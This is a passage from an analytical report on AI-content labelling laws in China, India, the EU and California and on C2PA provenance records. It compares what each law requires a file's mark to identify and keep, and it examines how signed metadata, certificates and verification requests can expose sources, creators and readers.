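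Private parties can obtain logs too. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). In January 2026, a second judge upheld a separate order to hand logs over. Most of the people who had written those chats had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI could not keep its promise to delete chats while the preservation order stood, so a court can extend a company's published retention period for everyone at once.

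Providers also start keeping logs for new purposes without a court order. Anthropic's 30-day rule reversed its promise of zero retention for customers who use its strongest models. The reason is serious, and the safeguards are stricter than usual. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Still, a customer who chose the service because it kept nothing now has to accept a record or use a weaker model, and investigators with a warrant can obtain that record whatever the reason for keeping it.

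India's government has widened its powers over platforms. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), an amendment in October 2025 formalised a central portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices, with little transparency and few safeguards. Four months later, a further amendment to the same rules added the identity-disclosure rule. Courts have resisted some of the expansion and suspended parts of the rules that apply to digital news media, but a court order can't restore a person's anonymity after a platform has revealed their name.

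Logs can also leak. An attacker who copied a provider's account records would get names, prompts and uploaded files together, including photographs like the employee's original, with the four faces unblurred. Encryption and access controls reduce this risk, but the provider can remove it only by deleting the records.

This doesn't rule out all logging, because a provider that kept nothing could not have noticed the banned accounts or found the output behind a victim's complaint. A preservation request is narrower than general retention because it keeps one suspected account's records while everyone else's expire. It works only if somebody identifies the account before the provider deletes the data, which may happen within 30 days of the user deleting it. When abuse is discovered months later, the records will often be gone, and a provider can prevent this only by keeping everyone's records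 longer.

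## What the laws require content to carry

Investigators must know which company keeps a log before they can request it, and a mark in the file can identify that company. China, India, the EU and California now require AI companies or platforms to put a mark in AI content. Their laws differ on what the mark must identify, how much of a file's history it must preserve, and whether anyone may remove it.

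### Who has to comply, and since when

China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the broadest. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes duties for AI services, app stores and the platforms that distribute content. The law firm DS Avocats adds that users must declare AI content when they upload it. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and sets the wording, size and data format of the labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes an English translation, describes such standards as having almost the force of law.

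India's rules followed in February 2026 and apply to intermediaries, a legal category for services that handle other people's content. It is unclear whether that includes a company like the one behind the blurring tool. In July the junior technology minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* interprets the marking duty as covering any tool that can create or modify synthetic content. WITNESS thinks the wording could reach model developers but expects the duty to fall on platforms in practice. An intermediary that doesn't comply loses its exemption from liability for what its users post.

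Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, who use such systems in their work, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The Code of Practice is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 50, but signing it isn't conclusive evidence that they do. In the Code, "will" introduces what signatories must do, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce what is optional, and much of the dispute over the Code is about which of these words to use.

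California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) originally covered only large AI providers. AB 853 amended it in October 2025 and moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 takes effect. AB 853 also added duties for online platforms with more than two million monthly users, starting on 1 January 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices, starting on 1 January 2028.

### What has to be marked

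China's standard has the widest scope, covering text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes. On a picture, the visible label has to mention AI and sit at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, or 150 pixels on a phone photograph of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels. A video has to show the label from its opening frame, for at least two seconds at normal speed. A sound file can have a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

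India's rules cover only sound and pictures that seem real. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* defines these as material that an algorithm has created or altered so that it seems authentic and shows a person or event that viewers would probably take for real. The final rules exclude routine AI help such as colour correction, noise reduction and transcription. The government also dropped a proposal, which WITNESS had called impractical, for the visible label to cover 10% of the content. Labels on pictures now only have to be prominent, and a sound file has to begin with its notice.

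California's requirements apply to images, video and sound but not to text. Providers must embed a hidden mark, which the act calls a "latent disclosure", and must offer users the option of a visible one, which it calls a "manifest disclosure". The second term is unrelated to a C2PA manifest.

The EU covers all four kinds of output, including text. Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Code's drafters concluded that no single technique yet achieves all four for most content, so signatories have to combine two layers:

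1. The provider records in the file's metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content, then signs and time-stamps the record.
2. The provider hides an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

The watermark identifies copies that have lost their metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need no mark at all. A product that keeps its output in a closed environment can also use a single layer of marking. Providers may switch to another technique, even a single one, if they can prove to regulators that it works at least as well.

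The marks and detectors together must keep working after recompression, screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, as far as is technically feasible. Detectors must also work after small local changes. The Code gives the example of a user who blurs faces for privacy before checking a file. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. One permitted way is to put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which company's detector to use.

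The forger's injured worker would need a mark in all four places if the forger had used a tool that the law covers. It is less clear whether the employee's picture of the fire door, with its four blurred faces, would need one. Article 50 exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input, and blurring four faces might qualify. In India, the blurred picture still shows an event that viewers take for real, but the blur may count as routine editing. China's standard lists services that manipulate faces among those that typically need a visible label. A provider that isn't sure will probably mark everything, since a missing mark can bring a penalty and an unnecessary one rarely will, so the employee's honest picture would carry the same AI mark as the forgery.

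### What the identifier points to

China's standard specifies the contents of the hidden record, including the names of its fields. The AI service writes one line of text into the file's metadata under the keyword "AIGC". The table shows what that line would contain after the factory picture reached a social media platform.

| Field | What it holds | In the factory picture |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if somebody suspects it | 1 |
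| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service | The company behind the blurring tool |
| ProduceID | The unique number that the AI service gave this content | The number of the blurred picture |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the AI service | Whatever the company chose to add |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distributing platform | The social media platform |
| PropagateID | The unique number that the platform gave this content | The number of the post |
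| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Whatever the platform chose to add |

Values 2 and 3 suit a platform that finds no hidden record and can rely only on the uploader's word or its own suspicion.

This record is easier to forge than a C2PA manifest. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* summarises a Chinese guide for image files that puts the fields into XMP, a common metadata format that ordinary software can edit. The reserved fields can hold a signature, but the standard doesn't require one. Its sample security code has 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of an output from SHA-1, an older hash function. If a company stored only a plain hash, anyone who changed the fields could calculate a matching new one. The standard also permits watermarks but doesn't require them, so a screenshot can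 remove every identifier except the visible label.

None of the seven fields names the user. But each of the two numbers refers to one particular picture, and the companies that issued them may have logs that connect the picture to an account. An authority that found the picture of the door could therefore use the numbers to ask the AI company who made it and the platform who posted it. Outsiders couldn't normally use the numbers to tell that two pictures came from the same account, because each picture gets new ones. But the standard doesn't stop a company from building an account code into its numbers, which would let outsiders link the pictures. The standard also defines a provider as an organisation or an individual, so a lone developer who offers an AI service to the public may have to put a personal name or code into every file.

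India requires the hidden mark to include "a unique identifier" for the intermediary's computer resource. This wording allows two systems. An intermediary could use one code for its whole service, so that the anonymity set would be all of its users. It could also give every file its own code, as in China, and keep a list that connects codes to accounts. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes identifiers that link the content to the intermediary's computer resource, which fits both readings. WITNESS warns that nothing prevents the government from making intermediaries match identifiers to accounts, which would be possible only if they used per-file codes and kept such a list.

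California's latent disclosure must state the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. The EU Code requires signatories to record only whether AI was involved, with no identifier for each file, although the certificate behind the signature will normally reveal which company signed. Of the four regimes, the EU's requires the least information that could lead to a person.

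### Are the earlier steps kept?

China allows only one hidden record per file. The AI service that first writes the record also puts its own name and number in the fields meant for the platform. Each platform that distributes the file then replaces those details with its own. If the newsroom ran its own distribution service, its name would disappear from the record as soon as someone reposted the picture on another platform.

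In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu, who heads the technology bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China, says the regulator designed the system around what most platforms can afford. The system therefore records only the most recent distributor and doesn't rely on complex watermarks. A full list of distributors would grow with every repost, and each platform would have to read it, extend it and pass it on.

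The single record makes it hard to trace a false picture to its source. Suppose the picture moves through five platforms. A copy from the fifth names only the AI service and the fifth platform, so an investigator who wants to know who posted it first has to go to the AI service or ask the platforms one by one. The record is even less helpful if two AI tools have worked on the file. The standard has one field for the producer and doesn't settle whether the second tool should overwrite it. If the forger's tool overwrote the field, the record of the blur would disappear. If it left the field alone, the picture with the injured worker would carry the number of the employee's blurred picture. But a record with so little history also exposes fewer of the people who edited or shared the picture.

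India's rules don't require content to carry any history of how it was made or changed. WITNESS argues that they trace content "to the platform, not the process". It wants the record to work like a recipe, showing which parts came from AI, which came from people and how they were combined. In one of its examples, a human rights organisation uses AI to subtitle its footage, and the footage is then permanently tied to a platform's identifier, with no record that the AI only wrote the subtitles.

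The criticism is fair if the mark is for viewers, but the Indian government has more than one purpose for it. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that the labels and "traceable metadata" should help users recognise synthetic material and prevent deception or misuse. NDTV describes the aim as making AI creations traceable to their origins. An investigator needs little more than the platform's identifier to know which company to ask, but the identifier doesn't show a viewer whether AI blurred four faces or invented an accident.

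WITNESS also objects that India doesn't require an open standard or a signature. Every intermediary can invent its own format, which checking tools elsewhere may be unable to read, and without a signature nobody can tell whether someone has altered the data. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reports that an Indian official didn't want to endorse any single effort such as C2PA. That explains why the rules don't name C2PA, but WITNESS points to California, which requires data to follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body without saying which one.

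In California the provider's hidden mark describes only the provider's own step, so the act doesn't create a provenance chain, but it does protect an existing one. From 2027, large platforms will have to detect standard-compliant provenance data, show users that it is available, and let them inspect it. Stripping this data, as all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test did when they deleted a video's credentials, will be illegal for large platforms if done knowingly.

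### Should the EU have made the history compulsory?

WITNESS had asked the drafters of the EU Code to make system provenance data compulsory and to protect personal provenance data, with the rights-holder in control of the personal data. The final text follows the second request more closely than the first. It encourages providers to keep any privacy-sensitive data in a separate part of the metadata, which is close to the separation WITNESS wanted. But the only system information that a signatory has to record is whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Recording the kind of operation, such as "object removal", is optional, and so is using standards for tracking a file across several programs.

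The argument for requiring a history is that a record of operations could distinguish the employee from the forger, which a bare AI mark can't do. Providers also have little reason to keep such a record voluntarily, because recording every operation adds expense and may make their customers' pictures look more heavily manipulated than those from a competitor that records nothing.

There are several arguments against it:

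- **The law behind the Code.** Article 50 requires providers to make AI output detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. It doesn't mention a history of edits, and a code meant to help companies comply with the article could hardly demand one.
- **Cost and immature standards.** The Code recommends putting several AI operations into a single marker to reduce the burden on providers, and its drafters acknowledge that metadata standards need more work before they can carry richer information.
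- **Exposure.** Making system data compulsory is safe only if it excludes previews of earlier versions and the technical details that can identify someone in a small group.

The legal objection explains the outcome best, but it applies only to the Code, not to what EU lawmakers could require by amending the AI Act. The privacy objection is weaker against a short record than against a full chain. A compulsory field giving the type of operation and the region of the picture it changed would have shown readers that AI blurred four areas, without revealing a preview, a location or a name.

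### Is personal data kept out?

California has the clearest definitions. Under the act, as AB 853 amended it in 2025, provenance data is personal if it contains personal information, or if it contains unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. System provenance data can't reasonably be associated with a particular user, and it concerns either the type of device, system or service or the content's authenticity.

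WITNESS's distinction depends mainly on whether the data describes a tool or a person. California's depends on whether the data can be linked to a user, which handles borderline cases better. For example, a 2:40 a.m. timestamp describes a machine's action, but in a factory with six people on the night shift, it might count as personal under California's distinction.

However, the definitions fit badly with the act's marking duty. Every latent disclosure must include a unique identifier, which looks like personal provenance data if the provider's log connects it to an account. The act forbids the provider's public detector from displaying personal provenance data, but the identifier remains in the file.

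The Code says signatories are "encouraged" to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". Because "encouraged" applies to the whole sentence, it is hard to read as a ban on including such information. If the information is strictly necessary or the user requests it, it must comply with EU data protection law, which applies whether or not a company signs the Code. The Code also only encourages signatories to store this information separately.

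Signatories have to time-stamp the signed metadata wherever the system knows the time, and that time could be revealing. The employee could avoid giving a name, and the tool could omit its version number, but the file would still show when the tool signed the blurred picture. A less exact time, such as the date alone, would better protect employees on the night shift.

China's standard has no field for the time, the user or the place, but it doesn't forbid companies from putting such details in the content number or the reserved fields. China's general privacy law may limit what companies can do with these details. WITNESS says that India's rules don't require data minimization or consent, and don't protect against identifiers being linked to users. It adds that enforcement of India's data protection law is still at an early stage.

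### May a newsroom delete a source's name?

Suppose the employee had entered a name in the blurring tool, whose maker has signed the EU Code, and the tool had written the name into the signed metadata. Suppose also that the newsroom had deleted the name before publishing the picture.

The Code's non-removal measure directly binds signatories, not the newsroom. Signatories must make their best efforts to keep the metadata markings on files that people put into their AI systems. They must also prohibit users, in their terms or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with such markings, and may not offer tools whose purpose is to defeat them. If the newsroom intentionally removed markings, it could therefore breach its contract with the AI company without breaching the Code.

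That depends on whether the name is part of a "metadata marking". If the company followed the advice to store personal details apart from the AI transparency metadata, the newsroom can delete the name without changing the marking. If everything is in one signed record, simply deleting the name breaks the signature and looks like tampering. C2PA's redaction procedure avoids this and keeps the statement that AI was involved.

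The Code also makes an exception for good-faith changes that are necessary to keep the information accurate and functional, or for "specific legitimate processing, such as for security audits and research purposes". Protecting a source isn't listed, although "such as" suggests that other purposes can qualify. The drafters mention journalistic source protection in the measure on logging and fingerprinting but not here, so an AI company could argue that they left it out deliberately. The better reading is that a newsroom may remove the name, since the measure exists to keep AI content recognisable and the name doesn't help with that. But deleting the whole record also removes the AI marking, so a newsroom that deliberately did this to hide the name would probably breach the company's terms.

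The duty to keep markings creates a more practical danger. If an editor sharpens a signed photograph with another signatory's AI tool, the tool has to try to preserve the existing markings. A cautious company may copy everything, including a name that the source forgot to remove. An explicit exception for source protection would have settled both situations.

The same deletion has different consequences under the other laws. In China, the name isn't a required field, so the newsroom could remove it and keep the label. But the content number can also lead to the source, and DS Avocats reports a strict prohibition on tampering with or deleting the marks. Article 10 of the measures targets malicious removal, so a newsroom could argue that its deletion is allowed, though the outcome would be uncertain. India forbids platforms from enabling anyone to change, suppress or remove the marker. WITNESS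 concludes that if the metadata makes a user identifiable, nobody has a lawful basis for correcting or redacting it.

California is the easiest case. Its ban on stripping system provenance data will apply to large platforms, not to an ordinary newsroom. Even a platform could remove the source's name, as long as it left the system data in place.

### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record. In the Geopolitechs account, Yu says that the major platforms complied quickly and that labelling expanded rapidly, but he is an official judging his own system, and his account doesn't establish how much AI content still circulates without a label. Yu also says that the system doesn't require detection and relies on users' declarations and identification by the platforms. Somebody who removes the hidden record, crops out the visible label and declares nothing therefore has a fair chance of going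 undetected.

India requires its largest platforms to ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, verify the answer with automated tools or other technical means before publication, and label content they confirm is synthetic. WITNESS objects that detectors still make too many mistakes to support a legal duty and that users have no procedure for contesting a wrong result. In the factory's picture, for example, a detector could find the AI blur and the platform could then label the whole scene as synthetic.

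A further set of Indian amendments would require visible labels to stay on screen throughout a video and intermediaries to follow the technology ministry's written advisories and guidelines. In August, the rule on advisories was still a proposal that the ministry might adopt separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), although *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Shah and Sundaram, 2026) had described the package in April as though it were already law. That rule could affect anonymity more than the labels, because the ministry might use an advisory to specify what the unique identifier contains without amending the rules again. An advisory would still have to state its legal basis and stay within the parent act.

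In the EU, the transition for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so there has been little time to enforce the marking duty. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. California's act allows a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. Its rule against stripping provenance data, which could do the most to keep a file's history intact, hasn't taken effect yet.

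| | China | India | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026, platforms from 2027, recording devices from 2028 |
| What must be marked | AI text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Realistic synthetic sound and pictures | AI text, images, sound and video, with an exemption for standard editing | AI images, sound and video from large providers |
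| What the identifier names | The AI service, the latest platform and the individual file | The intermediary's computer resource | Nothing beyond AI involvement, though the signature normally reveals the signer | The provider, the AI system, the time and the individual file |
| Are earlier steps kept? | No, only the AI service and the latest platform | Not required | Optional | Not required, but large platforms may not knowingly strip existing system data from 2027 |
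| Is personal data barred? | No rule in the standard, and no field for the user | No rule in the marking duty | Discouraged in the Code, and subject to data protection law | Not from the file, but the provider's detector may not show it |
| Who may remove the mark? | Nobody may do so maliciously | Intermediaries may not enable removal | Signatories must try to keep metadata and forbid users to remove it, except for legitimate processing | Large platforms may not knowingly strip system data from 2027, but may remove personal data |

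## How provenance records expose sources, creators and readers

None of the four marking regimes requires the factory picture to carry the employee's name, but the provenance record can still identify the employee. A tool may add a name unless the user finds the setting that prevents it, and a few technical details that look harmless on their own may together fit only one person on the night shift. Readers are also at risk, because checking a file can leave a record of the check on a server.

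### WITNESS's seven scenarios

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026, describes these risks in seven scenarios. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, an accompanying research paper contains the technical analysis.

All seven scenarios are invented. Techdirt, which quotes the report at length, calls them fictional, although WITNESS's catalogue entry uses the phrase "real-world scenarios" and the organisation drew on the experience of journalists, film-makers and human rights defenders. The scenarios can show that a harm is possible and how it would come about, but not how often it happens. The table gives six of them as Techdirt and the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk describe them.

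| Who | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Documentary film-maker | She submits a clip anonymously, but her software has attached her account details. |
| Reporter | She exposes government wrongdoing, and an "anti-disinformation" law has tied her identity to her tools. |
| Local newsroom | It hides its part in an investigation with a foreign partner, and the provenance record reveals it. |
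| Anonymous video producer | He takes care to hide his identity, and compulsory provenance data gives it away. |
| Human rights organisation | It takes strict precautions with war crimes footage, and the signature of a rarely used tool leads back to it. |
| Content verifier | A government refuses someone a role in checking content because of that person's views. |

WITNESS traces such harms to three causes, which it calls regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. The film-maker's trouble comes from how her software was built, and the reporter's from a law. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, WITNESS says the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who makes credentials mandatory without understanding what they disclose.

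### A name attached by default

Early versions of C2PA let a manifest name people. In January 2024, version 2.0 barred explicit personal information from C2PA's own assertions. Kaye and Dixon report that the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) first met a month later, partly to provide another way to record identity, and approved its identity assertion that September. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) tells news publishers that C2PA alone now covers only hardware and software, so a newspaper that wants its name on a picture needs the CAWG assertion.

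An identity assertion contains the hashes of other assertions in the manifest, including the hard binding, and a signature over that list. The signature can come from the named organisation's own credential, or from a company that has checked a person's accounts elsewhere. Kaye and Dixon describe an Adobe system that relies on LinkedIn's identity checks, and LinkedIn's partners include DigiLocker, the Indian government's document wallet. Andy Parsons of Adobe told them that CAWG could probably also work with Apple's and Google's wallets and with Estonia's government ID. The signature is much harder to fake than a typed caption, which helps photographers who want credit but also makes it hard to deny for someone who never meant to sign.

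In WITNESS's scenario, a film-maker's distributors require her to use software that asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. The setting that would keep those details out of her files is in an advanced panel she has never opened.

The usual reply is that identity is optional in C2PA. The coalition's list of mitigations, C2PA (2024), recommends that tools let creators opt in and show them the information before signing. The default in the film-maker example is also hypothetical. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*, an Adobe manager demonstrates a feature of the editing program Premiere that lets users choose whether to add their identity.

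But C2PA only recommends these protections, so a software maker can ignore them. Adrian Gropper raised a deeper objection in *C2PA Specifications*, a discussion on a web standards mailing list, when C2PA published its first draft in 2021. He wrote that the decision to post anonymously "is almost never mine alone", since platforms impose conditions and nobody can foresee how data brokers will later use what they collect. Optional protections help only people who know about them and are free to use them. Gropper's point applies to the film-maker, whose distributors chose her software.

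### Device, time and place

A file with no name in it can still reveal where somebody was. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites the case of the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee. In 2012, while he was hiding from the Belizean police, the magazine Vice published a photograph of him that still contained the phone's location data, which showed that he was in Guatemala. This was ordinary, unsigned metadata, and a signed location would be harder to dismiss as a mistake or a forgery.

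In a small group, the phone model recorded in a capture manifest can be enough to identify a photographer. Suppose managers know that one of the six people on the night shift took a picture, and the manifest names a model that 5% of people own. The chance that none of the other five owns that model is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the model alone would probably identify the photographer. For a model that 30% of people own, the chance falls to 17%. The file can omit the time and location because the managers already know the shift and the place.

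The newsroom can redact the phone's details and the location. But according to C2PA's list of mitigations, it can't redact an entry in the list of actions without invalidating the manifest or making a new claim. Redaction also doesn't change earlier copies. C2PA warns in its harms modelling that if a repository allows lookups by watermark or fingerprint, someone may still find an older manifest containing the sensitive information.

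Files keep their provenance records when they become part of a larger work. In the Premiere demonstration, the program kept the credentials of every imported clip and packaged them into the exported video. This helps prove where each shot came from. It could also reveal a local newsroom like WITNESS's if its foreign partner exported a film containing one of the newsroom's clips and nobody checked the ingredients.

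### Reused certificates and rare tools

Every manifest contains its signer's certificate. Paquin points out that anyone can therefore link files signed with the same certificate, even if it doesn't name a person. If the employee's phone used one certificate for all its photographs, the managers could compare the picture of the door with photographs that staff had sent them by email. If the certificates matched, they would know which phone took the picture and could identify its owner from the email. The method would rarely work on social media today, because platforms remove most manifests.

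Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using each certificate only once, though Paquin notes that the issuer can still trace the certificates. Stronger cryptography can also limit what the issuer knows.

WITNESS's human rights organisation runs into trouble without any personal certificate. In safe regions it signs footage in its own name, because courts and monitoring bodies give more weight to material from a known source. In a conflict zone it leaves its name out, but uses the same software. Techdirt quotes the steps that follow:

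1. A state finds the tool's signature on the conflict footage, which has entered a semi-public record.
2. It searches an index of published manifests for the same signature.
3. It finds the organisation's public archive, which shows that the organisation uses this tool.
4. It combines this with what it knows about who has staff in the region.

The anonymity set is everyone who was using that tool in that region at that time. If an application has millions of users there, the match reveals almost nothing about who the user was, but if three organisations use it and only one of them has staff nearby, the match identifies that organisation. A specialist tool built for human rights work could therefore expose its users more than an ordinary phone would, even if it writes very little into the file.

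This scenario is a problem for WITNESS's own policy. WITNESS wants system provenance data to be compulsory, and that data includes the tool's name, which endangers the staff in this case. WITNESS (2026) also asks for provenance that preserves privacy, and its *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026) warns that persistent identifiers can let people be linked across contexts. These positions are compatible only if the compulsory record may omit the name of a tool that few people use, or replace it with a broad category such as "camera app". California's test is whether someone could reasonably associate the data with a particular user. That test would allow these exceptions, but a fixed list of system fields would not.

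### Patterns across many files

Details that are harmless in one file can identify someone when files are combined. WITNESS, quoted by Techdirt, gives the example of a state scraping a manifest repository to map a photographer's movements over months. Identifying someone doesn't take many files. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A manifest that includes location and time supplies one such point per picture.

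The danger depends on how many manifests someone can search. When Kaye and Dixon finished their research in mid-2025, few external repositories existed, and many manifests were probably stored only inside the files. But they found larger collections starting to form. Adobe's tools could store manifests in a public cloud service, and a large content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites' files close to their readers, automatically stored the images it transformed, along with their credentials.

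C2PA replies that its specification doesn't require anyone to store manifests remotely or to open a repository to public queries. Its lookup interface also starts from a picture, watermark or manifest identifier that the searcher already has, so it is badly suited to finding everything recorded near a certain factory. But C2PA's harm table (C2PA, 2024) lists broad searches by location as a "significant concern", because searching for content is one of the uses that news organisations want. A government could also build its own index from files on public websites, without using a repository. Platforms' habit of deleting manifests currently protects people against this, but California will restrict the practice from 2027, at least for system data.

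### Requests sent while signing or checking

Signing and checking often involve other companies' servers, and each server can log the request.

| Request | Who receives it | What the log can show besides the time and network address |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp for a new signature | Time-stamping authority | A hash of the signature |
| Status of a certificate | The certificate's issuer | Which certificate the program asked about |
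| Storing a manifest | Repository | The whole manifest |
| Fetching a manifest | Repository | Which manifest the reader wanted |
| Checking for an AI mark online | AI provider | The file, or data computed from it |

The time-stamping authority never sees the picture, and a hash on its own reveals nothing about it. Once the picture is published, however, anyone who has the file and can search the authority's log can compute the same hash from the file's signature and find the entry. If the employee's phone had requested the stamp over the factory's wireless network, the entry would show the factory's network address and a time to the second. Publishing the picture without the capture manifest would remove this link, but it would also remove the proof of the picture's history.

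Readers leave similar traces. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, WITNESS describes someone who sees a suspicious image on social media, checks its provenance and unknowingly sends a server their network address, approximate location and the time, all linked to that image. C2PA's specifications contain no consent mechanism or opt-out. One-time certificates help photographers but make the problem worse for readers. If thousands of files share a certificate, a request to check its status doesn't reveal which file the reader has open, but if the certificate signed only one photograph, it does.

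A website already records the same kind of log entry when someone views a picture on it. A provenance check also lets another party see what people in many places are examining, and it singles out those who were curious or suspicious enough to check. This added exposure is serious for a reader in a country that punishes interest in a banned video.

Much of this exposure is avoidable. C2PA notes that programs can use its specifications entirely offline, and it designed them so that normal playback doesn't fetch data from remote servers. If a manifest is complete and has a stored time-stamp and certificate status, a program can validate it on the reader's own device. The reader depends on a server mainly when the manifest is missing and the program has to look for it, which is the normal case on today's platforms.

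The European Commission's Code covers one of the five requests. Under sub-measure 2.1.3, signatories whose detectors need an upload may not collect more personal data than detection requires, except for purposes such as security and voluntary feedback. They must delete the file after the check but may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse, so a record that somebody used the detector may remain after the file is deleted. The Code also encourages signatories to request only data that is computed from the content and doesn't reveal what the content depicts, and it lets them publish their detectors as software that people run on their own computers.

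These rules bind AI companies that sign the Code and cover detectors for AI marks, but not time-stamping authorities, certificate issuers or newspapers' manifest repositories. In the EU, general data protection law applies to all three. Elsewhere, a reader may be protected only by the operator's privacy policy.

### When a name becomes a condition of publishing

A law could make the optional identity assertion a condition of publishing. In a passage on Techdirt, WITNESS imagines a government that makes journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The government wouldn't have to change C2PA's specifications, and the resulting files would look the same as those of a newspaper that signs by choice.

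None of the four regimes described earlier does this. China comes closest because its Cybersecurity Law requires services that publish users' posts to collect their real identities, so the number that a platform writes into an AI file can lead to a verified name.

That example can count against WITNESS's concern as well as for it, because governments were demanding real names long before C2PA existed and can continue without it. But signed credentials would make those demands easier to enforce. A platform's software could reject every upload that lacked a valid identity assertion from an approved issuer, without anyone reading the posts. Users would also find it harder to use a false name, because they would have to get it signed.

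Pressure can also come from copyright law. EU law lets rights-holders reserve their works against text and data mining, which includes much AI training, and the European Commission has been consulting on technical ways to express such a reservation. CAWG's method attaches the reservation to each file through a C2PA manifest. Project DisCo, a blog backed by the technology industry, objects that this attaches personal identity data to the files. The blog's backers have a commercial interest in weak opt-outs, but WITNESS, which doesn't share that interest, reached a similar position. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists an October 2026 submission with Digital Medusa that urges the Commission to reject C2PA for copyright management because of the risks to anonymity and safety. C2PA (2026) had already stated that opt-out assertions are outside its scope, but confirmed that third parties can extend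 the specification to meet other needs.

If the Commission endorsed a method that required a verified name, photographers could have to choose between staying anonymous and controlling how their work is used, even if no government intended that result.

### What C2PA foresaw

The coalition expected most of these problems. WITNESS led its harm assessment, whose current version dates from June 2024. A task force rated each possible harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. The ratings reflect the judgement of the task force and the experts it consulted, who were mostly thinking about products that didn't exist yet.

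| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence in C2PA's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer ways to stay anonymous | High | High | Earlier leaks of location metadata, and phone data used to identify people |
| Governments force journalists to identify themselves | High | Moderate | "Fake news" laws that require registration |
| Tracking of viewers through remotely stored data | Moderate | High | Tracking pixels |
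| Broad searches by location | High | Moderate | News organisations' wish to search |
| Restrictive speech laws enforced through repositories | High | Low to moderate | Possible demands on repositories for sensitive data |
| People assume that unsigned media is false | High | High | Sources that can't or won't use C2PA tools |

C2PA addresses these harms partly through its specification, which keeps explicit personal information out of C2PA's own assertions, doesn't require sensitive data and allows redaction. The other protections depend on guidance. C2PA advises tool makers to get consent before they gather information, and it advises repositories to let creators delete their manifests or block queries. It also plans to lobby governments against laws that would misuse the standard.

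Kaye and Dixon reviewed version 2.1 of C2PA for the World Privacy Forum, using the specifications, developers' public discussions and interviews. They conclude that implementations could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance. They also found that neither C2PA's nor CAWG's technical documents defined "identity", so it is hard to tell what a rule against identity data excludes. C2PA concedes that information may still be disclosed inadvertently and that states may misuse the system, "including via legislative approaches".

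The gap between rules and guidance matters more than any single missing feature. WITNESS's *Human Rights In Standards* (2025), which draws lessons for standards bodies, recommends both guidance documents like C2PA's and oversight that continues after a standard is finished. Without that oversight, C2PA can foresee the film-maker's problem and still have no way to find the product that causes it.

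### Printer dots and the Reality Winner case

Colour laser printers are the best-known precedent for a hidden mark that can expose a source. Many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern of one Xerox model and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots helped the authorities trace counterfeit money, but they also mark ordinary documents, and buyers had generally not heard of them.

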